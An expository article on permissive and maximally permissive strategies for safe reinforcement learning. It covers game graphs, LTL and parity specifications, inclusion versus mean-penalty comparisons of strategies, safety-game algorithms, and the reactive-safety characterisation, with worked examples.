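# Permissive strategies for safe reinforcement learning

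## Background: two-player games, specifications and reward learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to obey fixed rules, in many cases from the first step of training. One way to do this is to use a permissive strategy, which gives the agent a set of allowed moves at each step. The agent can pick any of these moves without breaking the rules, and the strategy allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy ("memoryless" and "winning" are explained below). The notion comes from the theory of infinite games. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) defined it for the design of controllers in *Permissive strategies*, and Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) combined it with reinforcement learning in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal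 logic constraints*.

### A robot with a rule and an unknown reward

Wen and colleagues use a small example that contains all the difficulties. Two robots take turns moving on a square grid. The environment robot must step to an adjacent cell every turn, and the designers do not control it. The system robot may step or stay where it is, but must never share a cell with the environment robot. A human operator decides, for their own purposes, which of the system robot's moves earn reward, and the system robot sees the amount only after it has moved.

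Larger systems can also have a known rule and an unknown reward. For a self-driving car, Wen and colleagues write that the fixed requirements include keeping to the correct lane and stopping at red lights, while the preferences of the people who work with the car may become known only in use. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes collision avoidance in driving as a common motivation for work on safe learning.

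An ordinary learner finds out how good a move is by making it, so it discovers which moves lead to collisions by colliding. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the unsafe exploration problem.

A designer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty *c* from the reward at each one, but it is hard to know how large *c* must be. If a short cut past the other robot brings extra reward *g* and ends in a collision with probability *p*, taking it still increases the expected reward whenever *p·c* is smaller than *g*. To rule it out, the designer has to set *c* above *g/p*, but here the designer knows neither number, because *g* depends on the operator's reward and *p* on the other robot's behaviour. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training and can converge toward safe behaviour, but as *ProSh* (2025) points out, they give no formal guarantee, either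 during training or for the learned behaviour. A penalty of any size also works only through experience, so the robot has to collide, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid collisions.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two grid worlds in which a penalty alone did not keep the agent safe. In the first, the floor is slippery, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into lava. The agent achieved a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrols the grid, and the agent receives −1 for being caught. It never learned to keep away, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. The penalty in both worlds was no larger than the reward for the goal. A harsher penalty might well have made the agent more careful, but it would not have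 guaranteed safety.

### The game graph

Any guarantee about the robot requires a model of everything that can happen to it, usually a two-player game on a finite graph. Such games first appeared in the study of automata and logic and were later used in program verification (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, *Games on Graphs*, 2023).

Each vertex of the graph describes one situation and belongs to either the system or the environment. A token starts on one vertex, and the owner of the current vertex repeatedly moves it along an edge to the next. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. The resulting infinite path is called a *play*. In the robot problem, a vertex records each robot's cell and whose turn it is, so a 4 × 4 grid gives 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 vertices.

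A *strategy* for the system picks a move for every finite history ending in one of the system's vertices. Histories can be arbitrarily long, so a strategy can be an infinite object. Practical strategies use a finite *memory*. They have a finite set of memory values, a rule that updates the value after each move, and a rule that chooses a move based only on the current vertex and memory value. A strategy is *memoryless* if its choice depends only on the current vertex. Memoryless strategies are enough for some tasks but not others. For example, a robot that must keep visiting both ends of a corridor one cell wide has to remember which end it visited last, because that determines which way it should move from a middle cell.

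The *specification* defines which plays are acceptable. A strategy is *winning* from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The *winning region* is the set of vertices from which the system has a winning strategy.

The winning region is easy to work out for the two robots. If they are in cells that share a side and the environment robot is to move, it can step onto the system robot, so the vertex is outside the winning region even though no collision has happened yet. If they are in different cells and the system robot is to move, it can always stay safe. When the environment robot is next to it, the system robot steps sideways to a cell diagonal to the environment robot, and otherwise it stays put. On the four-by-four grid, this gives 240 winning vertices for the system's turn and 192 for the environment's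 turn, or 432 out of 512. In the remaining 80, the robots have already collided or the environment robot can cause a collision immediately.

The model treats the other robot as an opponent, although nothing in the problem makes it hostile, because a winning strategy then needs no estimate of the robot's habits, and the guarantee still holds if those habits change. Pranger and Könighofer do the same in their patrol world, where they assume that the patrolling figure may act in the worst possible way. Their agent, confined to moves that are safe under this assumption, quickly learned to reach the goal. However, a strategy that has to win against every possible opponent is cautious, and it excludes moves that would be safe with any actual robot.

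### Rules about infinite plays

Specifications need a precise language, and most of the work on this subject uses linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas start from plain statements that are true or false at each vertex, such as "the robots share a cell", and combine them with *and*, *or*, *not*, *if … then* and a few operators about time. For a statement *p*:

- □*p*, "always *p*", holds if *p* is true at every step from now on.
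- ◇*p*, "eventually *p*", holds if *p* is true now or at some later step.
- □◇*p*, "always eventually *p*", holds if at every step there is still a *p* to come, so that *p* is true infinitely often.

The collision rule is □¬(same cell), where ¬ means *not*. If the robot must also keep returning to a charger, the specification becomes □¬(same cell) ∧ □◇(at charger), where ∧ means *and*. A specification can also relax the assumption that the environment is hostile. In one variant of the grid problem, Wen and colleagues require the system robot to visit two corners infinitely often only if the environment robot visits the other two infinitely often. If the environment robot stays in one part of the grid forever, the system robot doesn't have to keep visiting its corners.

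One half of the charger specification, never colliding, is a *safety* specification, because any play that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation. The other half, returning to the charger, is a *liveness* specification, because any finite stretch of play has some continuation that satisfies it. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) illustrate the difference with a coffee machine. "After someone presses the emergency button, the machine never brews again" is a safety requirement, and brewing even one cup afterwards violates it permanently. "After someone presses the coffee button, brewing eventually starts" is a liveness requirement, and a wait of a thousand steps doesn't prove a violation because brewing may still start later.

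Liveness specifications are awkward for a learner because a penalty has to be given at a particular step, and there is no single step at which a liveness specification is violated. A designer can penalize the robot for every hundred steps it spends away from the charger, but that enforces a different and stricter rule.

### The parity condition

Algorithms for games rarely work on formulas directly. They use a single format, the *parity condition*. Every vertex carries a natural number, its priority, and the system wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some authors take the largest instead, and one can translate either convention into the other.) Three plays, written as sequences of priorities, show how it works:

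- 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, … The smallest number that keeps returning is 1, so the system loses.
- 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … with only 2 from then on. The system wins, since 1 occurs only three times.
- 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, … The smallest number that keeps returning is 0, so the system wins.

Returning to the charger fits the format if the charger gets priority 0 and every other vertex gets priority 1. The collision rule also fits if collision vertices get priority 1 and lead only to one another, while all other vertices get priority 0. After entering a collision, a play visits only vertices with priority 1.

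In a parity game, the system has a memoryless winning strategy wherever it has a winning strategy at all, a result that Bernet and colleagues take from earlier work. The corridor robot needs memory because its specification, "visit the left end infinitely often and the right end infinitely often", is not a parity condition on the original corridor graph. We first have to enlarge the graph to express it as a parity condition.

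The same enlargement works for every LTL formula. A program translates the formula into a *deterministic parity automaton*, a finite machine that reads a play vertex by vertex, updates its internal state, and has a priority on each state. The automaton accepts a play exactly when the play satisfies the formula. Pairing each vertex of the game with each state of the automaton gives a larger graph, and the automaton's priorities turn it into a parity game. In the corridor, the automaton has to track which end comes next, so a middle cell splits into several vertices. A memoryless strategy can send the robot left from one and right from another, because the graph now stores the memory the strategy would otherwise need. The automaton must be deterministic because the system has to choose its moves without knowing what the environment will do later, so it can't use a nondeterministic automaton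 that guesses the rest of the play. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) describes this as the usual method for LTL.

The size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Building a correct system from an LTL formula is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm avoids doubly exponential time in the worst case. Typical cases are easier, since often only a small part of the graph matters for deciding the winner. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) therefore constructs the automaton piece by piece and keeps checking whether the part built so far is enough to determine the winner.

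### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning describes the robot's situation in slightly different terms. The agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, chance determines the new state, with fixed probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In a game, the environment takes the place of chance. A strategy in game theory is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning.

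Since a play never ends, the plain sum of its rewards may be infinite. The usual way out is a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards in the order in which they arrive, the discounted reward of the play is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the same stream starting one step later is worth 9. One strategy can lead to many different plays, so we need a convention for scoring the whole strategy. In a Markov decision process, the score is the average over random outcomes. Wen and colleagues use the worst case, the lowest discounted reward the environment can force on the system, which is consistent with treating the environment as an opponent.

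Many learning methods work with *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(*s*, *a*) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew all the Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest one. At first it knows none of them, so it starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them as it goes. After taking *a* in *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in *s′*, it applies the Q-learning rule

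Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′* and α is a small step size. The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just seen and what it had expected. Against an opponent the rule needs a minimum wherever the environment moves.

An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never correct its early mistakes. It therefore has to *explore*, for example by choosing a random action in one step out of ten. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the correct values assumes that the agent tries every available action in every state infinitely many times. For the robot on the grid, this includes every move that ends in a collision.

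But the assumption covers only the *available* actions, and the designer decides which those are. Shortening the list does not harm the method. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Q-learning makes it easy to pick the best action among the admissible ones. Choosing the list is harder. If it contains only the moves of one winning strategy, the robot never breaks a rule, but it has nothing left to learn and the operator's reward does not affect what it does. A longer list can let the robot earn more reward, but one move too many may be enough to let it collide, or to let it put off going to the charger for ever without making any single identifiable mistake. The designer therefore has to work out which moves to allow so that nothing the learner tries can break the specification.

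## Permissive strategies and how strategies are compared

A *non-deterministic strategy* gives the learner a list of allowed moves. It assigns a non-empty set of moves to every finite history that ends in one of the system's vertices, and the system may take any move in that set. An ordinary strategy is the special case in which every set has exactly one move. A game usually has many winning non-deterministic strategies, and some allow much more than others, so a designer needs a way to compare them.

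Comparing the moves that strategies list at each vertex can be misleading, because a strategy may list many moves at vertices that no play following it can reach. Bernet and colleagues therefore compare the plays the strategies allow.

### Behaviours and inclusion

The *behaviours* of a strategy σ from a vertex *v*, written Beh(*v*, σ), are all the plays that start at *v* and in which the system makes only moves that σ allows. The environment can make any move. If σ is not winning from *v*, Bernet and colleagues define Beh(*v*, σ) as the empty set. Without this convention, the strategy that allows every move would be the most permissive in every game.

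A strategy σ *includes* a strategy σ′ if

Beh(*v*, σ′) ⊆ Beh(*v*, σ) for every vertex *v*.

Two definitions build on inclusion:

- A strategy is *permissive* if it is winning and includes every memoryless winning strategy.
- A strategy is *maximally permissive* if it is winning and includes every winning strategy.

The strategies that it has to include may themselves be non-deterministic. If a game had two maximally permissive strategies, each would include the other, so they would allow exactly the same plays. Wen and colleagues call such strategies equivalent, and in this sense a game has at most one maximally permissive strategy. (The term has a second use. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, apply it to a set of strategies that has every winning strategy as a member, which does not require any single strategy to allow all their plays.)

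Bernet and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a strategy to allow more behaviours. The first is tolerance of temporary faults. If a robot's steering jams for a few seconds and its strategy allows only a left turn, the robot has to wait for the fault to clear. A more permissive strategy may allow another move that the robot can still make. The second reason is later refinement. A designer can add a requirement to a finished controller by deleting some of its moves, but this doesn't work if the strategy has only one move per step. Reinforcement learning inside a permissive strategy refines it in the same way, using the reward to choose which moves to drop.

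Both reasons would favour a maximally permissive strategy, but a game with three vertices shows why it makes sense to settle for a strategy that includes only the memoryless ones.

### A game with two largest memoryless strategies

The game comes from Bernet and colleagues. Its vertices are *a*, *b* and *c*, and all three belong to the system, so there is no opponent to worry about. Vertices *a* and *b* have priority 2 and *c* has priority 1. The moves are

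*a* → *b*, *a* → *c*, *b* → *a*, *b* → *b*, *c* → *b*.

Under the parity condition, the system wins exactly when it visits *c* only finitely often. The only loop through *c* is *a* → *c* → *b* → *a*, so the system must take this loop only finitely many times.

A memoryless strategy picks a non-empty set of moves at each vertex. There are three such sets at *a*, three at *b* and one at *c*, which makes nine strategies. A strategy loses if it allows both *a* → *c* and *b* → *a*, because the play can then keep going round the bad loop. Four of the nine do so, and the other five win. Two of the five include all the rest:

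- The *no-detour* strategy drops *a* → *c* and keeps the other four moves. It allows the play *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, … among others.
- The *no-return* strategy drops *b* → *a* and keeps the other four moves. It allows the play *a*, *c*, *b*, *b*, *b*, … among others.

Neither strategy includes the other, since each play belongs to only one of them. Their union allows all five moves, so it also allows the play *a*, *c*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *b*, …, which visits *c* infinitely often and loses. Any memoryless strategy that included both would have to allow every move that either allows, so it would be this losing union. A permissive strategy for this game therefore needs memory.

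One bit of memory is enough. The strategy of Bernet and colleagues allows every move at first and drops *b* → *a* once the play has made its detour through *c*, so the play has to stay at *b* from then on. The bit should record whether the play has used the move *a* → *c*, not just whether it has visited *c*, because a play that starts at *c* must still be free to alternate between *b* and *a*, as the no-detour strategy allows.

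This is only one of many permissive strategies for the game. Bernet and colleagues note that a strategy could also keep *b* → *a* available until the play has passed through *c* five times. More generally, for any number *k*, the *k*-detour strategy allows every move until the play has used *a* → *c* *k* times, then drops *a* → *c*. Each of these strategies wins, because the play visits *c* at most *k* + 1 times (the extra visit is for plays that start there). Each is permissive if *k* is at least 1, because the no-detour strategy makes no detours and the no-return strategy makes at most one. Each also allows more plays than the one before. No winning strategy allows all the plays that these strategies allow, because it would have to allow another detour after any number of them, and so would allow detours for ever.

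The family also shows what "memoryless" adds to the definition. Suppose a winning strategy uses *M* memory values. If it allowed a play to make *M* + 1 detours, it would have the same memory value at two of them, and the play could repeat the stretch in between forever and lose. So a winning strategy with *M* memory values allows at most *M* detours, and the *M*-detour strategy includes all such strategies. Bernet and colleagues say that their approach extends to requiring a strategy to include all winning strategies with memory of size *M*, but they leave this generalisation aside because of the extra notation. Requiring it to include only the memoryless ones is the case *M* = 1. This is the weakest of these requirements, but a strategy that meets it always exists, whereas one that includes all winning strategies may not. The requirement is also not empty in any parity game, because memoryless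 strategies win from every position where any strategy wins.

### Combining the memoryless strategies

Wen and colleagues give a short argument that a permissive strategy exists in every finite game that the system can win. A finite graph has only finitely many memoryless strategies, so we can give each winning one a tag, store the tags in memory and combine the strategies into one. The combination can work as follows:

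1. At the start, the memory holds the tags of all memoryless winning strategies.
2. At each of the system's vertices, the combined strategy allows a move if at least one strategy whose tag is still in memory allows it.
3. After the system has moved, the memory loses the tags of all strategies that did not allow that move.

The combined strategy includes every memoryless winning strategy, because a play that follows one of them never removes that strategy's tag. The combined strategy is also winning. The set of tags can only shrink and never becomes empty, so it eventually stops changing. Any strategy whose tag remains allows the whole play, and since that strategy is winning, the play satisfies the specification.

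In the three-vertex game, the combined strategy is stricter than the one-detour strategy. A play that starts at *a* may go to *c* on its first move. If it goes to *b* and back to *a* instead, only strategies without *a* → *c* remain, since no memoryless winning strategy allows both a return to *a* and a detour. The combined strategy allows exactly the plays that some memoryless winning strategy allows, and every permissive strategy must allow at least these plays.

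This method is computationally infeasible for all but tiny games. With a hundred system vertices and two safe moves at each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ memoryless strategies to tag, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bernet and colleagues avoid listing the strategies by keeping counters of how often the play has visited odd priorities.

If no memoryless strategy wins, the definition adds no requirement beyond winning, so any winning strategy is permissive, as Wen and colleagues note. The robot that must keep visiting both ends of a corridor has no memoryless winning strategy on the original graph. A strategy that shuttles it back and forth would therefore count as permissive, although it leaves the robot no choice. Enlarging the graph until the specification becomes a parity condition gives the definition some content again, but "memoryless" then refers to the larger graph, so which strategies count as permissive depends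 on the automaton used to build it.

Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, define permissiveness without going through parity games. They study Muller games, in which the winner depends only on which set of vertices the play visits infinitely often. They score each set that would make the opponent win by how many times the play has visited the whole set since last leaving it. In every Muller game, the winning player has a strategy that keeps all these scores below 3. They call a winning strategy permissive if it includes every strategy with this property.

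Their example resembles a corridor with three cells. From the middle cell, the system chooses which end to go to. The opponent can hold the play at either end for as long as it likes or send it back to the middle. The system loses if the play returns to the middle infinitely often but visits only one of the ends infinitely often. At the first choice, a permissive strategy has to allow both ends. After a trip to the left end and back, it has to allow the right end and may also allow the left end again, but it can't keep allowing the left end forever if the play never goes right.

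### Counting blocked moves

Inclusion cannot rank two strategies when each allows a play that the other does not, as with the no-detour and no-return strategies. A second approach gives every strategy a number. *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games* (Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, 2009) attaches a weight to each move, and a strategy incurs that weight as a penalty whenever the play reaches a vertex where the strategy blocks the move. In the games studied, the system has to reach a goal, and a strategy's penalty is the highest total over the plays it allows. The lower the penalty, the more permissive the strategy. With this measure, a best strategy that needs no memory exists whenever the system can win, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

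A strategy that allows more plays can have a higher penalty. In an example from Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, the system is at a vertex *d* and can go straight to the goal or to another vertex, where it will have to block a losing move of weight 6. Blocking the move to that vertex has weight 2. The strategy that blocks it has a penalty of 2, and the strategy that leaves it open has a penalty of 6, although the second includes the first. Because blocking a move early can avoid a larger penalty later, they say that their measure is not comparable with the earlier notions of permissiveness.

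In a parity game the play never ends, so the total penalty can be infinite. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use the long-run average. For a play that satisfies the parity condition, the *mean penalty* is

lim sup (1/*n*) × (total weight of the moves blocked in the first *n* steps), as *n* → ∞.

The limit superior covers plays whose average does not converge, and is the highest value that the average keeps returning to. A play that violates the parity condition has an infinite penalty. The mean penalty of a strategy from a given vertex is the supremum over all plays the strategy allows from that vertex, so it is infinite if even one of them violates the parity condition.

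Let every move in the three-vertex game have weight 1. The no-detour strategy blocks one move at each visit to *a* and none elsewhere. On the worst play, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, …, it incurs a penalty of 1 at every second step, so its mean penalty is 1/2. The no-return strategy blocks one move at each visit to *b*. Every play it allows eventually stays at *b* and incurs a penalty of 1 at every step from then on, so its mean penalty is 1.

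No winning strategy has a mean penalty below 1/2, with or without memory. Against any winning strategy, some play takes *a* → *c* and *b* → *a* whenever the strategy allows them. The strategy must block *a* → *c* at all but finitely many of this play's visits to *a*. After the play takes *a* → *c* for the last time, every visit to *a* incurs a penalty of 1, and every visit to *b* either incurs a penalty of 1 or leads directly to *a*. At least one of any two consecutive steps therefore incurs a penalty of 1.

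| Strategy | Permissive? | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No detour | No | 1/2 |
| No return | No | 1 |
| One detour, then stay at *b* | Yes | 1 |
| At most *k* detours (*k* ≥ 1) | Yes | 1/2 |

The no-detour strategy is thus as good as any by this measure, although it is not permissive. The strategy that stays at *b* after one detour includes the no-detour strategy but has twice its penalty. The *k*-detour strategies all have the same penalty because a finite stretch of play does not affect a long-run average.

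To compute mean penalties, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues translate the game into a *mean-payoff parity game*. In such a game each move has a weight, and the system tries to satisfy the parity condition while making the long-run average of the weights as high as possible. At a vertex *q*, the system announces the set *F* of moves it allows, and the opponent chooses one of them, because the penalty depends on the worst allowed play. The announcement has a weight of −2 times the total weight of the blocked moves. The factor of 2 is needed because each step of the old game takes two steps in the new one. For the no-detour strategy on its worst play, the weights are −2, 0, 0, 0, repeated forever, which average −1/2. In general, the best average in the new game is the negative of the lowest mean penalty in the old one.

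A vertex with *k* moves has 2ᵏ − 1 possible announcements, so this translation can be exponentially large. A second translation avoids this by going through the moves one at a time. The system allows or blocks each move, and when it allows one, the opponent can claim it. After the last move, play follows whichever move the opponent claimed most recently. Deciding before seeing the whole set doesn't hurt the opponent, because it has an optimal strategy that ranks the moves in a fixed order and takes the highest-ranked one available. It can follow this strategy by claiming a new move whenever that move ranks above its current one.

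The second translation has polynomial size, and Bouyer, Markey and colleagues use it to prove that deciding whether the system can win with a mean penalty of at most a given number *x* is in NP ∩ coNP. This means that either answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Parity games without penalties are in the same class. The researchers also give an algorithm that computes the lowest penalties in time proportional to *n*^(*d*+3) · *m* · *W*, for *n* vertices, *m* moves, *d* priorities and a largest weight of *W*.

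Unlike inclusion, the mean penalty always has an optimum, but reaching it can require infinite memory. Suppose the system must keep returning to a charger but can stay away by repeating one move of weight 2. The strategy must then block this move from time to time. Blocking it once every *k* steps gives an average penalty of 2/*k*, and if *k* grows after each visit to the charger, the average falls to 0. A strategy with finite memory cannot do this because *k* grows without bound.

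Penalties guarantee an optimum, which has made them useful where inclusion fails, including in models with probabilities. Goeminne and Monmege (2024), in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, use them for games with several players, each with their own goal. They look for one non-deterministic strategy per player such that every way of choosing among the allowed moves gives a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. When combinations of strategies are compared by inclusion, there may be no most permissive one, so they set upper limits on the penalties and ask whether some combination stays within them.

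Inclusion is the more informative comparison when the learner's reward is unknown. If one strategy includes another, the larger one allows everything the smaller one does, so the best reward the learner can secure is at least as high, whatever the reward is. A lower mean penalty does not guarantee this. If the only reward in the three-vertex game is for moving from *a* to *c*, a learner confined to the no-detour strategy earns nothing, even though that strategy has the optimal penalty. A learner that may make one detour and must then stay at *b* can collect the reward once, and with discounting, an early reward may be most of the total available.

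## When one strategy can contain every winning strategy

If the system only has to avoid certain vertices, the game always has a maximally permissive strategy, and a short algorithm finds it. Some other games, such as the three-vertex game, have none.

### Safety games

In a *safety game*, some vertices are forbidden, and the system wins a play if the play never enters one. The priorities are those of the collision rule, 1 for forbidden vertices and 0 for all others, and once a play has entered a forbidden vertex, the environment can keep it among forbidden vertices for ever. The algorithm of Bernet and colleagues works with a set *W* of vertices that may still be safe:

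1. Put every vertex that is not forbidden into *W*.
2. Look for a vertex in *W* that belongs to the system and has no move into *W*, or that belongs to the environment and has at least one move out of *W*. Remove it from *W*.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such vertex is left.

At each of the system's vertices in *W*, the strategy then allows every move that ends in *W*. Here is a game with six vertices, of which only *x* is forbidden:

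| Vertex | Owner | Moves to | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | environment | *x* | leaves it out from the start |
| *p* | environment | *x*, *s* | removes it first |
| *r* | system | *p*, *x* | removes it second |
| *q* | environment | *r*, *s* | removes it third |
| *s* | system | *q*, *s*, *t* | keeps it |
| *t* | environment | *s*, *t* | keeps it |

At first the algorithm can remove only *p*, because the environment can move from there to *x*. Vertex *r* also has a move to *x*, but the system can still choose *p* instead. Once the algorithm removes *p*, both moves from *r* lead out of *W*, so it removes *r* too. The environment can now leave *W* by moving from *q* to *r*, so the algorithm removes *q* and stops with *W* = {*s*, *t*}.

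The resulting strategy blocks a single move, *s* → *q*. After that move, the environment can force a visit to the forbidden vertex *x*. It can go from *q* to *r*, the system must then go to *p* or *x*, and from *p* the environment can go to *x*. Looking only a move or two ahead would not reveal this, since neither *q* nor any vertex the environment can reach from *q* in one move is forbidden.

In the game with two robots on a four-by-four grid, the algorithm removes the 48 vertices from which the environment robot can immediately cause a collision, and then stops.

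The strategy wins from every vertex in *W*. It always allows at least one move, because the algorithm would have removed any system vertex that had no move staying in *W*. The environment's vertices in *W* have only moves that stay in *W*. A play that starts in *W* and follows the strategy therefore stays in *W*, which contains no forbidden vertices. The strategy is also memoryless.

The strategy also includes every other winning strategy. To see why, first note that the environment can force a violation from every vertex that the algorithm removed. From the first vertex removed it can do so in one move, and from each later one it can force the play to a forbidden vertex or to one removed earlier. Now take any strategy σ′ that wins from a vertex *v*. If σ′ allowed a play from *v* to leave *W*, the environment could force a violation from there, and σ′ would not be winning. So every play that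 σ′ allows from *v* stays in *W*, and the strategy built by the algorithm allows all such plays.

### Why other games have no largest strategy

Bernet and colleagues also prove the converse. If a parity game has a maximally permissive strategy, then the system wins every infinite play that stays in the winning region. Such a game is effectively a safety game in which the forbidden vertices are those outside the winning region.

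For the proof, suppose that some infinite play *P* = *v*₀, *v*₁, *v*₂, … stays in the winning region and loses. Let σ be a strategy that wins from every vertex of the region.

1. For each number *n*, define a strategy σₙ for plays that start at *v*₀. During the first *n* steps, as long as the play has followed *P*, σₙ allows only the next move of *P*. After *n* steps, or as soon as the environment leaves *P*, σₙ switches to σ and starts it afresh from the current vertex.
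2. Each σₙ is winning. The switch happens at a vertex in the winning region, because *P* stays in the region and the environment has no move out of it. From then on the play follows σ and satisfies the parity condition. The steps before the switch make no difference, because they do not affect which priorities occur infinitely often.
3. Suppose that a maximally permissive strategy τ exists. It includes every σₙ, so it allows the first *n* steps of *P*, for every *n*.
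4. A strategy that allows every finite beginning of a play allows the whole play.
5. So τ allows *P*. But *P* loses, so τ is not winning, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument depends most on step 4. A strategy can only block individual moves, based on the history so far. To exclude *P*, it has to block some move of *P* after a finite number of steps, and σₙ allows that move when n is large enough.

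The argument holds even if τ has infinite memory. The same proof also works if τ has to include only the winning strategies with finite memory, because σ can be memoryless in a parity game, so σₙ only needs to count up to *n* and record whether the play has left *P*.

A game with two vertices shows how staying in the winning region can fail. Bernet and colleagues give both vertices to the system. Call them *y*, with priority 1, and *z*, with priority 2. The moves are

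*y* → *z*, *z* → *y*, *z* → *z*.

The system wins if it visits *y* only finitely often. It can do this from either vertex by going to *z* and staying there, so the winning region is the whole graph, and a strategy that merely stays in the region allows every move. It therefore allows the play *y*, *z*, *y*, *z*, …, which the system loses because the smallest recurring priority is 1. The system loses only because it returns to *y* forever; no single move is fatal, since it can still win after any finite number of returns.

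The only memoryless winning strategy in this game always moves to *z*, so it is the largest memoryless winning strategy. The game still has no largest winning strategy overall, because for every number *k* some winning strategy allows *k* returns to *y*. A game can therefore lack a largest winning strategy even without conflicting memoryless strategies like those in the three-vertex game.

Turning the game into a safety game by changing its priorities does not get round the result, because it changes which plays count as wins. Any parity game can be turned into a safety game with the same winning region by giving priority 0 to every vertex in that region and priority 1 to every other vertex. Here, *y* and *z* both get priority 0, and the new game has a largest winning strategy. But that strategy allows *y*, *z*, *y*, *z*, …, which loses under the original priorities. If a robot must keep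 returning to its charger, the relabelled rule would only require that it always *could* return, and a learner could obey that rule for ever without returning.

### Reactive safety

A specification may contain a liveness requirement and still have a maximally permissive strategy, because the environment can make waiting too dangerous. Ehlers and Finkbeiner show this with a fuller version of their coffee machine. The machine has two buttons, for coffee and for emergency shutdown, and it can brew or signal a failure. At each step it first acts and then registers which buttons the user has pressed. It has to obey two rules:

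- After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must signal a failure at the next step or eventually brew.
- After someone presses the emergency button, the machine must never brew again.

Together, these rules are not a safety specification in the ordinary sense. If nobody presses the emergency button, a machine that never answers a request breaks the first rule, but after any finite wait it could still brew.

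A machine that can delay brewing cannot guarantee both rules, however. If it neither brews nor signals a failure at the step after the request, the user may press the emergency button. The machine then has an unanswered request and may no longer brew. To be sure of obeying both rules, it must respond at the very next step. With *c* for the coffee button, *f* for the failure signal, *b* for brewing and ○ for "at the next step", the first rule can therefore be replaced by

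□(*c* → ○(*f* ∨ *b*)),

where ∨ means *or* and → means *if … then*. This is an ordinary safety specification. (Ehlers and Finkbeiner give the replacement as □(*c* → ○*f*), which is slightly too strict, since the original rule also permits the machine to brew at the next step.)

They call a specification a *reactive safety* specification if every system that violates it can reach a finite history after which no system could still guarantee it. Ordinary safety is more demanding, because every violating play must have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The coffee machine that waits forever has no such beginning in the play where nobody presses the emergency button. But if someone does press it, the play reaches a history after which no machine could guarantee the specification.

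In game terms, a specification is a reactive safety specification if a strategy can fail only by letting the play leave the winning region. Bernet and colleagues found this condition for parity games, and Wen and colleagues accordingly state that maximally permissive strategies exist exactly for reactive safety specifications. Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that a specification is of this kind exactly when some ordinary safety specification is satisfied by the same systems.

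Whether a largest strategy exists depends on the game graph as well as the formula. On an open grid, "visit the charger infinitely often" has no largest strategy, because the robot can delay its return by any number of steps. If the robot instead moves around a one-way circular track with a charger and cannot stop, every play satisfies this formula, so the largest strategy allows every move.

### Testing a specification

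To find out whether an LTL formula is a reactive safety specification, Ehlers and Finkbeiner proceed as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton.
2. Remove every state from which no system can guarantee the specification. This amounts to solving a parity game.
3. Search the remaining states for a loop on which the system would lose.

If such a loop exists, a system can repeat it forever without leaving the winning region, so the specification is not reactive safety. If no such loop exists, the remaining automaton describes an equivalent safety specification, and the removal algorithm can compute a maximally permissive strategy from it.

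The coffee machine's automaton has six states, three for before anyone presses the emergency button and three for after. In one of the later three, a request is still pending for coffee that the machine is no longer allowed to brew. Step 2 removes this state. The machine must then avoid every action after which the user's next button press could lead there, which makes the earlier state with a pending request unreachable. Only these two states could produce a losing loop, so the specification passes the test.

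For an automaton with *N* states and *d* priorities, steps 2 and 3 take time *N*^O(*d*). Because of the doubly exponential translation in step 1, the whole test is 2-EXPTIME-complete. A reduction shows that no method can do fundamentally better. It takes any formula ψ and adds the requirement □◇*a*, where *a* is a new output that the system can switch on at any time. If some system can guarantee ψ, it can also delay *a* arbitrarily long, so the extended specification is not reactive safety. If no system can guarantee ψ, every system fails from the start, so the extended specification is trivially reactive safety. A test for reactive safety would therefore decide whether a system for ψ exists, which is known to be 2-EXPTIME-complete.

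A designer can avoid this problem by writing the rules in the simpler form φ₀ ∧ □φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ may refer only to the current step and the next one. The collision rule has this form, and so does "if the light is red, the car is not in the junction at the next step". Wen and colleagues state that, for these specifications, one can compute a memoryless maximally permissive strategy in time linear in the number of moves and the size of the formula.

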